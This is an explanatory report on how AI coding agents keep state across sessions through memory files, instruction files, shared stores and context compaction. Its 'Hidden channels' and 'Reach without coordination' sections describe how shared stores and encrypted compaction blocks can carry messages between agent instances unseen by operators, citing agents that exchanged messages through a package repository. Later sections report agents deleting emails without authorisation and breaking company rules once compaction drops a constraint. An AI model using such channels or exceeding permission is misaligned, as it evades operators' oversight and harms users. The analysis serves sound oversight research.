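# Shared state in AI agent systems: memory files, repositories and multi-agent workspaces

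## What an agent retains and loses when a session ends

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes what text is likely to follow. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on a very large body of text and adjusts in further rounds of training. After that, the weights stay fixed, no matter how many conversations the model has. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as opening files, running commands and searching the web, and continue until the task is done. People give agents work that outlasts any single conversation, but the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Any continuity comes from text that the surrounding software stored earlier and supplies again.

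*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model as a function, f(p) → a, that takes a prompt and returns an answer. A follow-up prompt p′ has to contain whatever still matters from p and a, because f has not changed. When a chat assistant seems to recall an earlier remark, the application has resent the conversation with the new message at the end. Coding assistants work the same way. According to *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026), the client program reassembles the instructions, tool descriptions and complete message history on every call, including results that nobody will need again.

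Engineers call such models "stateless", but Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this means only that the weights stay fixed during ordinary use. The product built around the model may keep logs, user profiles and documents for years. So "it remembers everything about me" and "it remembers nothing" are both wrong about most products, and Lin advises asking where a given product stores information and how it reuses it.

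Models read and write in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including both input and reply. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that fills this window, gives the model its tools and stores its state. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), which compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, lists the scaffold's parts as the control loop, the tool definitions, state management and the strategy for filling the context. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

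An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. A session is one instance's continuous work, from an empty context until that context closes. A run is all the work on one assigned task, which may take several sessions. An instance is defined by the text in its context, so successive requests could in principle go to different machines and still belong to the same instance, as long as each carries the same growing history.

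### One coding task through the loop

The mechanism is easiest to see in a small agent. Valente built one for teaching, called Ark, which is described in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026). Its central loop takes 18 lines of Python. One of Ark's test tasks concerns a toy online shop with an off-by-one error in how it splits its catalogue into pages.

Ark copies the project into a temporary directory and creates an empty list to serve as its memory. At each step, it sends the model a fixed set of instructions, the user's description of the bug, any local rules for the project, a short summary of what the agent has read and searched so far, and the last four steps in full. The model returns brief reasoning and one action, such as listing the files. Ark carries out the action, adds it and its output to the list, and assembles the next input. That input now includes the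 file listing, so the model can request the file that handles pages. This repeats until the model returns a patch, which is a list of changed lines. Ark checks the patch and shows it to the user for approval before applying it and running the tests. The page bug took six tool calls, 2,430 tokens and 18 seconds.

The model does not retain the file between passes, so its contents are available only because Ark includes them again. Ark includes only the last four steps, and a file from five or more steps ago appears only by name in the summary.

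Production agents send much more. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request to OpenAI's coding agent Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model first returned a block of reasoning and a command that prints the README. Codex appended both to the conversation, along with the command's output, and sent the whole list back, so the old prompt became an exact prefix of the new one. If the first prompt has p tokens and each step adds k, the n-th call sends p + (n − 1)k tokens, and all n calls together send np + kn(n − 1)/2. With an opening prompt of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 more per step, the hundredth call sends 104,000 tokens and the hundred calls together send about 5.45 million. Bolin acknowledges that the total grows quadratically. OpenAI's servers reduce the work by reusing earlier computation whenever a prompt begins exactly as a previous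 one did, but this gives the model no information that the prompt lacks.

OpenAI's interface also has an option that lets the client avoid resending the history with every request. Codex does not use it, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to serve customers who do not let OpenAI retain their data.

When the task ends, Ark's list is lost because it was held in the computer's working memory, and the next execution starts with an empty one. The lost list included the files that turned out to be irrelevant, the test output from before the fix, and any reason the model gave for changing one line and not the one next to it. The patched code remains, and so does a complete record of the exchange, because Ark writes every request and response to a plain-text log for debugging. But later executions of Ark don't read that log, so it doesn't help the next session.

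Pedada, Dhavala and Patil (2026) measured this kind of loss in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems*. In the first phase of their experiment, an agent built a data dashboard from a task description and a formatting specification, which named a background colour that appeared nowhere else. In the second phase, a new session received updated data and an instruction to regenerate the dashboard that didn't mention formatting. Across four public datasets, with three runs on each, the agent without memory completed 0 of 12 trials. Its dashboards failed only the check for the formatting specification. An agent that started from a small stored bundle completed all 12 with about the same amount of input (3,900 tokens, compared with 3,800 without memory). A third version, which received the full transcript of the first phase, used about twice as much input and completed 8 of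 12 trials. It produced no dashboard in the other four.

Pedada and colleagues acknowledge that twelve trials are too few to establish that the bundle beats the transcript. The bundle also included the finished dashboard from the first phase, so either that or the written specification could have preserved the colour. The zero is the reliable result. In a companion test on 24 business tasks, users could make up for the missing memory by repeating their requirements. The agent without memory then completed 19 tasks, with an average of 4.3 user turns, compared with 1.4 for the agent with the bundle.

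### Weights, context and external stores

State can exist in three places, which Lin calls parametric, contextual and external memory. They differ most in who can write to them and which instances can read them.

| Place | Who can write | How long it lasts | Which instances can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, through training; for public weights, anyone who can train a copy | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Every instance of that version |
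| Context | The user, the scaffold, the model through its own output, and any tool whose results enter the input | Until the session closes, or the scaffold shortens the history | That one instance |
| External stores | Any person, program or agent with write access | Until someone deletes or overwrites the content | Any instance whose scaffold loads the content or lets the agent open it |

The weights have the widest reach and are the hardest to change. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the knowledge in them as lossy, static after training, and difficult to audit or update precisely. An agent cannot write to them in the middle of a task. Lin notes that a company may use its logs as material for later training, but this process is slow, depends on the developer's choices, and produces a different version of the model.

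Almost anything can enter the context, including web pages that a search tool fetches and the output of failed commands, so people who have never used the agent can indirectly add text to the context. The context also collects the useful details of a session, and it is emptied when the session ends.

External stores are everything else: notes, databases, saved conversations and the code itself. For coordination, a shared store is anything outside the model that one session can write to and another can read. The bundles that Pedada and colleagues designed are shared stores. A colleague can load one and connect data from another region, and the new session then works under constraints that someone else set in an earlier session. Access rules determine how far one session can affect others in this way. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a common memory store in which ownership limits what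 each agent can read and write.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each new session with a fresh context window that doesn't include the earlier conversation, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. But it saves every message, tool call and result to disk as it works. A user can reopen a saved conversation, which puts the old text back into a context, or "fork" it, which copies the history into a second session and leaves the first intact. Even a fresh session's context contains some text before the user types anything. In the simulated session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the system prompt takes up 4,200 tokens and the agent's notes from previous sessions take up another 680.

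This division fits current products better than it fits some research systems. *LiveMem* (2026) adds a fixed-size memory state to the model. The state changes as input arrives and continues to affect the output after the original text has left the context, but it is neither a trained weight nor a piece of text. If such designs spread, the prompt will no longer be a complete record of what the model saw.

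### Reach without coordination

An AI system's power to carry out a long plan depends partly on what its sessions can pass on to each other. One argument that AI systems are powerful starts from scale, since an assistant that holds millions of conversations at once, all run on the same weights, has a reach that no human adviser has. But if a project needs a thousand working days, a thousand isolated sessions that can each do one day's work will all do the first day's work, because none can begin where another stopped. They also cannot divide the work, because an instance that cannot learn which part the others have taken may well choose the same part they do. Identical weights might lead separate instances to make compatible choices without communicating, and how much that weakens the limit is disputed, but the instances still would not know how far the work had got.

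A shared store may remove this limit. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, call the lack of memory between sessions a "continuity problem" and present external memory as the engineering solution. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* states that an agent with frozen weights can improve only through the state it retains. Companies build these stores so that agents can finish long tasks, but the stores also let many sessions work as one. They can also cause isolation to fail by accident, as in 2026, when about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages through a package repository.

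### Continuity of a plan

A plan can partly survive the end of a session. For it to survive fully, the next session needs the goal, the reasons for the goal and for the choices made along the way, the progress so far, and the commitments still open. Stores that preserve one of these often lose another.

Valente asked Ark to rename a public search function and update every use of it. Ark changed the definition and the visible test but missed some of the other uses, and one module still depended on the old name. The visible tests passed, and only a hidden evaluation revealed the break. A successor session that inherited only this repository would see the progress from the new name and could perhaps guess the goal. But it would find no reason for the rename and no record of the unfinished part, and the passing tests would make the rename look complete.

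Designers discard an agent's reasons more readily than anything else from a session. Pedada and colleagues deliberately discard the model's reasoning, tool logs and record of failed attempts because they judge that these help a later session too little to justify keeping them. That seems right for a weekly dashboard, but much less clearly so for a project of several months, where a successor that does not know why its predecessor abandoned an approach is liable to try it again.

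### Hidden channels

The same stores can also serve as hidden channels, which are paths of influence between instances that the operators did not intend, or whose content they do not or cannot read. For example, agents may use a package repository, which exists to deliver software, to leave each other messages. To prevent such unintended paths, an operator has to find out what every instance can write to and what every other instance can read, including places that nobody thinks of as memory.

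In the second case, the operator built the path on purpose but does not know what passes along it. Often the operator never looks, as with a notes file that an agent revises every session and its owner never opens. Sometimes the operator cannot read the content. When a Codex conversation grows too long, Bolin explains, OpenAI's server replaces it with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted block that preserves the model's "latent understanding" of what went before. The user's copy of Codex stores the block and sends it back with later requests, but only OpenAI's server can decrypt it. The block is therefore unreadable to the customer who runs the agent, but not to the company that serves the model. Within a single conversation, the block links an instance only to its own later work. If a scaffold passed the block to a second instance, it would create a channel whose contents were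 hidden from the customer who had set it up.

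## Memory files: standing instructions and the notes agents write

The simplest external store is a text file that the scaffold loads when a session starts, or that the agent can look up later. Coding agents use two kinds of memory file. People write instruction files on how the agent should work on a project in every session, and agents write notes on what they learned, for use in later sessions. A project's instruction file is usually in the repository, where colleagues can see every change to it, while an agent's notes are usually in a private folder on the user's machine.

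### Instruction files

Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and many other agents read one called AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source repositories that contain such a file. Anthropic advises users to add an entry when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when they retype a correction from the last session. Typical entries are build commands, naming conventions and rules such as "Run npm test before committing". Anthropic recommends keeping the file under 200 lines, because a longer file takes up more of the context and the model follows it less reliably.

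A single session may load several instruction files. In Claude Code, an organisation can install one for everybody on a machine, a user can keep one for all their projects, and a team can commit one to a repository. Claude Code joins these into one text with the broadest first, and none overrides another. If two conflict, Claude may follow either. Claude Code loads files from subdirectories only once the agent opens something there. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Codex also joins its files, from the top of the project down to the working directory, whereas Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, accepts several file names and uses the first it finds.

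Because of these differences, an instruction may never reach the model. Claude Code used to ignore AGENTS.md, and an earlier edition of Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* told users to import it through a CLAUDE.md. Since version 2.1.277, Claude Code can read AGENTS.md directly, but by default only if it finds no CLAUDE.md for the project. A personal CLAUDE.local.md also counts, so a developer who creates one for private preferences stops Claude from reading the team's AGENTS.md.

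*Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on nine tasks that each depended on one rule, running each task four times. When the rules were in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code obeyed them in 32 of 36 runs. When the file was renamed AGENTS.md, which the tested version ignored, Claude Code obeyed them in 14 of 36 runs, and the rules in those runs matched what the model tends to do anyway. All four failures with CLAUDE.md came from one task, in which the file stated in words that a certain rule had the highest priority. None of the other agents tested followed that priority either.

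Even a memory file that loads correctly only adds text to the model's context. The model usually follows that text but can ignore it. Anthropic therefore tells users to write a "hook" for anything that must happen at a fixed point, such as before every commit. A hook is a script that the scaffold runs regardless of what the model decides.

### How agents write and read their own notes

Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eleven coding agents in July 2026 and found that their memory designs differ mainly in who writes the notes and who reviews them.

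| Agent | When it writes | Who reviews a note before later sessions use it | What a new session receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | During the session | Nobody, though the user can open the files | The start of an index; details on demand |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Hours after the session | A second agent | A summary file |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | During the session, and after it in the background | The user, but only for the background proposals | Its instruction files and a private index |
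| Hermes (Nous Research) | During the session | No person, though software scans for malicious text | Two short files in full |
| Pi, Mini-SWE-Agent | Never | – | Nothing |

In Claude Code, the model decides what to save by judging whether it will be useful in a future conversation. It saves facts about the user, corrections the user made, pointers to outside resources, and decisions or deadlines that it could not work out from the code. It skips file locations, the program's structure and anything CLAUDE.md already covers. The earlier edition of the documentation listed build commands and debugging insights among the things Claude saves, but according to the current edition, Claude skips debugging fixes and anything else it can derive from the code. The change seems sensible because Claude can read the code in the next session, and notes on what the code contained last month may be wrong.

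Codex writes memories later, and only if the user has switched the feature on. Once a conversation has been idle for six hours, and if it is less than 30 days old, a background job gives the transcript to a small model, which writes a raw memory and a short summary (Vaughan, *Codex CLI Memories*, 2026). When enough raw memories have built up, a second agent merges them into a searchable file, also called MEMORY.md, and a brief summary that Codex puts into the system prompt of future sessions. By default, Codex handles up to 16 conversations each time it starts and keeps the latest 256 raw memories for merging (Vaughan, *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack*, 2026). Barbaste and colleagues add that the merging agent has no network access, can write only to local files, and never asks the user for approval.

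Because of the six-hour delay, a Codex session that starts five minutes after another has ended gets nothing from it through this route, whereas a Claude Code session can read the notes the earlier one left.

Gemini CLI once gave the model a tool called save_memory, which stored whatever the model passed to it. Google has removed that tool, and the model now edits its instruction file or a private index with the same tools it uses for code. A background agent also reads finished sessions and places proposed changes in an inbox, and the user decides which to apply. Barbaste and colleagues found no other agent among the eleven that has a person approve an extracted lesson before it is stored. However, the model's direct edits bypass the inbox.

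Storing a note does not guarantee that the model will read it in a later session. Claude Code divides its notes into an index, MEMORY.md, and one topic file per memory. At the start of a conversation, it loads the index up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. A write that takes the index past that limit still succeeds, but the scaffold returns an error with an instruction to shorten the file, because the next session will not load the excess. Topic files load only when the model opens them. The model has only the index lines to help it choose which ones to open, so it can also miss a useful note if its index line is vague.

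Hermes avoids this problem by keeping very little. One file holds up to 2,200 characters of general notes and another up to 1,375 characters about the user, which is about 900 tokens in total at four characters per token. Hermes loads both files in full at the start of a session and doesn't update that copy, so a note written halfway through is saved to disk at once but enters a context only in the next session. Keeping the start of the prompt unchanged saves computation, as it does for Codex. For anything older, the agent runs a keyword search over past conversations. OpenClaw, another open-source agent, offers a plugin that has a separate agent look through the memory before each reply.

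Products also differ in how widely they share notes. Claude Code keeps one folder of notes per repository on each machine. All working copies of the repository on that machine share the folder, but copies on other machines do not, and most subagents (agents to which the main one hands part of the work) start without the main conversation's notes. Codex's developers planned a single memory folder for all projects, according to *Commit graph* (2026), a mirror of the software's change history, so a lesson from one project could influence work on an unrelated one. OpenAI's *Memories* page tells teams to keep required rules in AGENTS.md or other files in the repository, and to treat memories only as a helpful local supplement.

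Codex also has a procedure for deleting memories. Each time it merges, it compares the current selection of raw memories with the previous one and labels each memory as added, retained or removed. As Vaughan describes in *Memory Lifecycle Management* (2026), the merging agent then deletes whatever depended on the removed ones. By default, Codex also drops memories that go unused for 30 days. Vaughan (2026), in *The Memory Architecture Playbook*, objects that under this rule a rarely used but important fact expires as soon as a trivial one. Claude Code's notes remain until the user or Claude edits or deletes them. Claude Code does delete old transcripts after a set period, so a note can outlast the only record of why the agent wrote it.

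Pi and Mini-SWE-Agent carry nothing forward except saved sessions. This clearly helps researchers who use Mini-SWE-Agent as a baseline, because every trial starts from the same state. It also means no old note can mislead the agent.

### A build rule that stops being true

Suppose a team's project downloads its libraries from an internal package server. On Monday the build times out. The user tells Claude Code that the server is moving to new hardware and that builds should use a mirror, a copy of the server at another address, until the move is over. The move isn't recorded in the repository, so it is the kind of fact Claude Code saves. The model writes the details in a topic file and adds a short line to the index: "Build from the mirror; the main package server times out."

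Three sessions later, the user asks for a new feature. The index loads, the model reads the line, and the build works on the first attempt. With the note, the agent avoids a timeout and the user doesn't have to repeat the explanation.

Two weeks later the move ends, and the team goes back to the main server and stops updating the mirror. No file in the repository changes, and nobody checks the agent's notes. The next session builds from the mirror again. The build succeeds, but it installs last month's version of a library. A test fails because a colleague's new code calls a function that the old version lacks. The agent mistakes this for a bug in the colleague's code and rewrites the call to suit the old library, so the test now passes on the agent's machine but fails on everyone else's.

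None of the designs above would reliably catch this. Claude Code records when it last changed the note, but a two-week-old rule is not suspicious in itself. Codex drops unused memories and ranks memories partly by use, but this one comes up in every build. A user with Gemini CLI's inbox would have approved the note, because it was true at the time. Hermes might lose the note if it needed the space, but it might equally lose one that was still correct.

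The topic file contained the condition "until the move is over", but the agent had no reason to open it because the index line looked complete. Including the condition in that line would have given the model a reason to ask. A periodic review could also help. *Anthropic tests 'auto dream' to clean up Claude Code's memory* (Sawers, 2026) reported in March that Anthropic was testing a feature that reviews stored notes and rewrites stale or conflicting ones. Such a review can easily find two notes that contradict each other, but here there is only one note, and the team knows the fact that contradicts it but has not written it down.

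*Memorix* measures a similar error. Zhang and colleagues gave agents programming tasks for particular versions of two Python libraries. The agents also received documentation for the right version, documentation for wrong versions, or no documentation.

| Documentation supplied | Matplotlib tasks passed | Torch tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Right version | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| None | 58.7% | 71.1% |
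| Wrong versions | 52.7% | 37.8% |

For Torch, the right documents added 4.5 percentage points and the wrong ones subtracted 33.3. If a stored document adds g when it is right and subtracts l when it is wrong, and it is wrong with probability q, it helps on average only if (1 − q)g > ql, or q < g/(g + l). For Torch, this limit is 4.5/37.8, or about 12%. For Matplotlib, where the gain was 7.2 points and the loss 6.0, it is about 55%. These were library documents, not an agent's notes, so the exact limits don't carry over. But they suggest that a memory has to be right most of the time to be worth loading when the model already knows the subject well.

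### Do instruction files help?

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the largest of the controlled tests discussed here. They tested four pairings of coding agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each pairing tried 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of real bug reports from 11 popular Python projects. None of those projects had its own instruction file, so the researchers also built CTXBENCH, a set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one.

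Every agent tried each task once without an instruction file and once with a file it had generated using the command that the agent's maker recommends. On CTXBENCH, each agent also tried each task with the developers' file. A task counted as solved if the agent's patch passed all the tests.

| Comparison | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated file against none, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
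| Generated file against none, CTXBENCH | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developers' file against none, CTXBENCH | +2.4% | 0.21 | about +19% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the files had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. None of these differences in success is close to that threshold, but the increase in cost from generated files is too consistent to be chance. For GPT-5.2 on CTXBENCH, the average cost per task rose from $0.38 without a file to $0.57 with a generated one.

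Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested the same question on newer models, using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The 17 tasks came from three Python projects with good AGENTS.md files. Khatri compared no file, the full file in every prompt, and a set of reference pages that the agent could open on demand. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of its attempts with no file, 55.6% with the full file and 55.6% with the reference pages. The corresponding figures for Codex were 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%.

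These differences are no larger than noise, but the study is small. Khatri calculates that a test of this size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that finding a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri's review of the near misses adds to the case against an effect. In one task, the agent needed to refresh a login token before it expired, but instead wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, it built the required optimisation but introduced a bug. The agents had the facts they needed but made poor engineering choices, which no list of project conventions would have corrected.

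The evidence on speed is less consistent. Khatri cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files reduced running time and output, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found more steps and higher costs. Khatri suggests two reasons why studies disagree: a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or hopeless for another, and the two earlier studies used different model families. The first is plausible, and Khatri's data support it. The second is mistaken, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested OpenAI's models alongside Claude and Qwen.

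### Why human-written files do better than generated ones

On CTXBENCH, the developers' files outperformed the generated ones (p = 0.038). This was one of four comparisons, and a common correction for that would require a p-value below 0.0125, so the difference is only suggestive. The developers' files helped three of the four pairings, all except the one with Claude Code.

The agents followed the files closely, so disobedience doesn't explain the poor results. They ran uv, a tool that installs Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files. Following every instruction takes work, even if the instruction isn't relevant to the bug. GPT-5.2 produced 22% more reasoning tokens on SWE-bench Lite with a generated file than without one.

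The files were often of little use to the agents. Nearly all those generated by Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 included an overview of the repository, which is meant to help an agent find its way. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps each agent took before it first touched a file that the real fix had changed, and the overviews did not meaningfully reduce the number. GPT-5.1 mini even took longer, using steps to search for the instruction file and read it, sometimes several times, although the text was already in its context.

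The most likely explanation is that a generated file repeats what the agent would find anyway, since the model that writes it has only the repository to work from and the agent can already read that. A developer can add information that isn't in the repository, such as which of two working tools the team prefers or what went wrong the last time someone changed a certain module. This would also explain why using a stronger model to write the file doesn't help much. When the two weaker models used files generated by GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5, their results improved by 2% on SWE-bench Lite and fell by 3% on CTXBENCH.

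The explanation does not fully fit the evidence. Eight of the twelve developers' files also contained overviews. When the researchers removed particular kinds of content from the generated files, the results did not change, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation that blames one kind. But Anthropic's current advice is consistent with the explanation. Claude Code can now propose cuts to a project's CLAUDE.md, and it targets directory listings and architecture descriptions while keeping pitfalls, reasons and unusual conventions.

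In one of Khatri's three projects, AGENTS.md warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, which an agent could otherwise learn only by wasting time on it. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with the file in every prompt. The average attempt shortened from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. Codex's running time did not change. The pattern rests on five tasks, and Khatri found it only when looking for an explanation afterwards, so it needs a proper test.

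Both studies also scored only whether the code passed its tests. A patch can pass those tests while ignoring a team's rule that every function must carry a certain kind of comment. The dashboard experiment by Pedada and colleagues did check whether agents followed such a rule, and the agent without memory never did.

### A test of stored project memory

Agents can inherit stored records as well as instruction files. Zhang and colleagues also tested such records on SWE-ContextBench, which links coding tasks to the histories of earlier, related work. An agent without memory solved 44.4% of the tasks. The best system that ran a new memory search for each task solved 59.6%, and *Memorix*, which selects the material for a project in advance and reuses that selection, solved 64.6%.

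A gain of 20 percentage points is much larger than any in the tests of instruction files, probably for two reasons. The benchmark consists of tasks for which relevant earlier work exists, which is not true of an average bug report. A history of related work can also show which approach succeeded, which is closer to the missing engineering judgement that Khatri identified. However, the researchers were testing their own system, and they chose and organised its material in advance. An agent has a harder job when it must choose a few lines to keep at the end of a busy session without knowing what the next session will need.

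## Compaction: replacing a long history with a shorter one

When an agent's history outgrows the context window in the middle of a task, the scaffold can replace the history with a shorter version so that the work can continue. Like writing notes for later sessions, this compaction requires choosing what to keep and what to drop. Afterwards, the agent can use only what the shorter version contains and what it can reread from files.

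### How it works

For *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built five versions of compaction into OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. In the default version, OpenCode checks the size of the context after each of the model's turns. If the context has reached a fixed threshold, OpenCode prompts the model to summarise its work, including "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". It then builds a new context from the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The new context contains the user's original message only if the summary repeats it.

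Scaffolds differ in when they compact and how much they keep word for word. Most wait until the window is 90–95% full, according to Salle and colleagues. Claude models' optional automatic compaction has a default threshold of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000, according to AWS's *Compaction*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a newer version, in which the application decides when to request a summary. The application can keep the latest turns word for word and continue working while the server writes the summary. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, can warn the model before compaction so that it saves important material to memory, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.

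### Summarising, clearing and keeping the original

Rombaut found seven compaction strategies in 13 open-source agents. They differ mainly in what the scaffold removes and whether the agent can get it back.

| Approach | What leaves the context | What remains | How the agent can recover the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | The whole history, or all but the latest turns | A summary that a model wrote | From project files, if the information is there |
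| Clearing | The output of older tool calls | The messages, the calls and a placeholder for each missing output | By running the call again |
| Preserving the lineage | The same as in summarising | A summary and the location of the saved history | By opening the saved history |

Clearing does not reword anything, so the user's instructions stay as written. In Anthropic's version, clearing starts at 100,000 input tokens by default and keeps the three most recent tool uses. After clearing, the server cannot reuse its earlier computation for the part of the prompt that changed. Clearing also does not remove messages or reasoning, which keep accumulating, so Salle and colleagues combined clearing with summarising.

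In the lineage-preserving version, OpenCode writes the full history to a file before each compaction and includes the file's location in the summary. Nothing is lost in principle, but the agent has no reason to check the file unless it detects a sign that something is missing.

Salle and colleagues compared the versions on PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. None clearly beat the default summary. Saving the full history made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, Opus 4.6 did about as well as before, but GPT-5.3-Codex lost more than half its score, ending at 0.18, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.43 instead of 0.59. The comparison used three papers with two runs each, so only the larger differences deserve much weight. Still,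 a developer who finds that a smaller summariser works with one model can't assume it will work with another.

### The tokens in one long run

The agent from the earlier arithmetic starts with a prompt of 5,000 tokens and adds 1,000 more at each step. If it runs for 1,000 steps without compaction, its last call sends 1,004,000 tokens and all its calls together send 504.5 million.

Now suppose the scaffold summarises the history whenever the context reaches T = 150,000 tokens, and each new context starts at s = 10,000, with 5,000 tokens of instructions and 5,000 of summary. The first compaction comes after 145 steps, and later ones come every 140 steps. Between compactions, each call sends about (s + T)/2 tokens on average, so N steps send roughly N(s + T)/2. This total grows linearly with the length of the run rather than quadratically.

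| Threshold | Compactions | Total input, including the calls that write summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 504.5 million tokens |
| 150,000 tokens | 7 | 79.3 million |
| 50,000 tokens | 24 | 30.5 million |

A lower threshold is cheaper, but it puts more summaries between the user's first message and the agent's last step. With a threshold of 160,000 tokens, the GPT models that Salle and colleagues tested averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run.

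### How loss compounds

The model writes each new summary from a context that begins with the previous summary, so if one summary omits a commitment, the next cannot copy it from there. If each summary keeps a given commitment with probability r, the commitment survives n successive summaries with probability rⁿ. With r = 0.98, it survives seven summaries with probability 0.87 and fifty with probability of about 0.36. A file that the scaffold reloads unchanged has no such copying loss, though the model can still ignore it.

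The formula assumes that every summary carries the same risk, regardless of what happened before, which is doubtful. Once the model has put a commitment under a heading such as "Constraints", it will probably be easy to copy into the next summary, while one mentioned only in passing may be lost in the first. If half of all commitments survive every summary and the other half survive each with probability 0.96, the average survival rate for the first summary is still 0.98, but 56% remain after fifty summaries instead of the 36% given by the formula.

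Salle and colleagues measured the loss from compaction on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and an executable copy. The first message contains three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation.

| Compaction | Average number of rules missing from the summary, out of three |
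|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |
| 30th | 2.65 |

The first summary kept 69% of the rules. If every later summary had done the same, less than 3% would have remained after ten, but 36% did. The independence assumption therefore fails here, and most of the damage comes early. This is partly because the models differ so much. Per compaction, the summaries lacked an average of 0.51 rules with Claude Opus 4.6, 1.76 with GPT-5.4 and 2.73 with GPT-5.3-Codex. The later averages also include only runs long enough to compact that often, so the set of runs changes. The figure of 0.36 is therefore a useful warning about small losses but a poor forecast for any particular agent.

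### Constraints that vanish while the work continues

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, posted that she had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it rapidly deleting her inbox. Her report prompted Wang, Zhang and colleagues to test whether compaction could cause this behaviour, in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026).

They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold summarised it, and the agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails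 in two of those (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). The experiment shows that compaction can make an agent delete emails without permission, but it does not reconstruct what happened in Yue's inbox.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found the same pattern across seven models. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work followed, and then the user asked for something that would break the rule. No model broke the rule when it was in full view. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of trials, compared with 47% when they had never received it. When the compacted context still contained the rule, the models always obeyed it.

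Chen then separated the effect of the lost rule from the effect of a long history. One model, GLM-5.1, obeyed the rule throughout an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. Given a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of trials, and when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero. The rate also depended on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's, though each figure comes from only 15 trials.

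Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for a company's own policies, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models learn general safety norms in training, but they can learn a particular company's policies only from the context. Chen's rates also depend on the test's tight word limits. Summaries of up to 300 words kept the rule 88% of the time, compared with 23% for summaries of up to 15 words.

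How often this happens in practice is less certain. The summarisers that Wang and colleagues tested kept an average of 17% of the constraints, but most were small open models working on long histories that the researchers had stitched together from separate conversations. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real sessions between developers and Claude Code, with 269 constraints, and found that the next summary kept 81%. That is probably the better guide to current coding agents. But the losses were uneven:

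| What the user specified | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| Features to build | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What the agent should leave alone | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. Work can't continue if the summary omits what to build, but it can easily continue if the summary omits that a directory is off limits. Prohibitions are also harder to recover from the files on disk, because half-built features leave traces in the code, whereas a directory that the agent was told to leave alone looks like any other.

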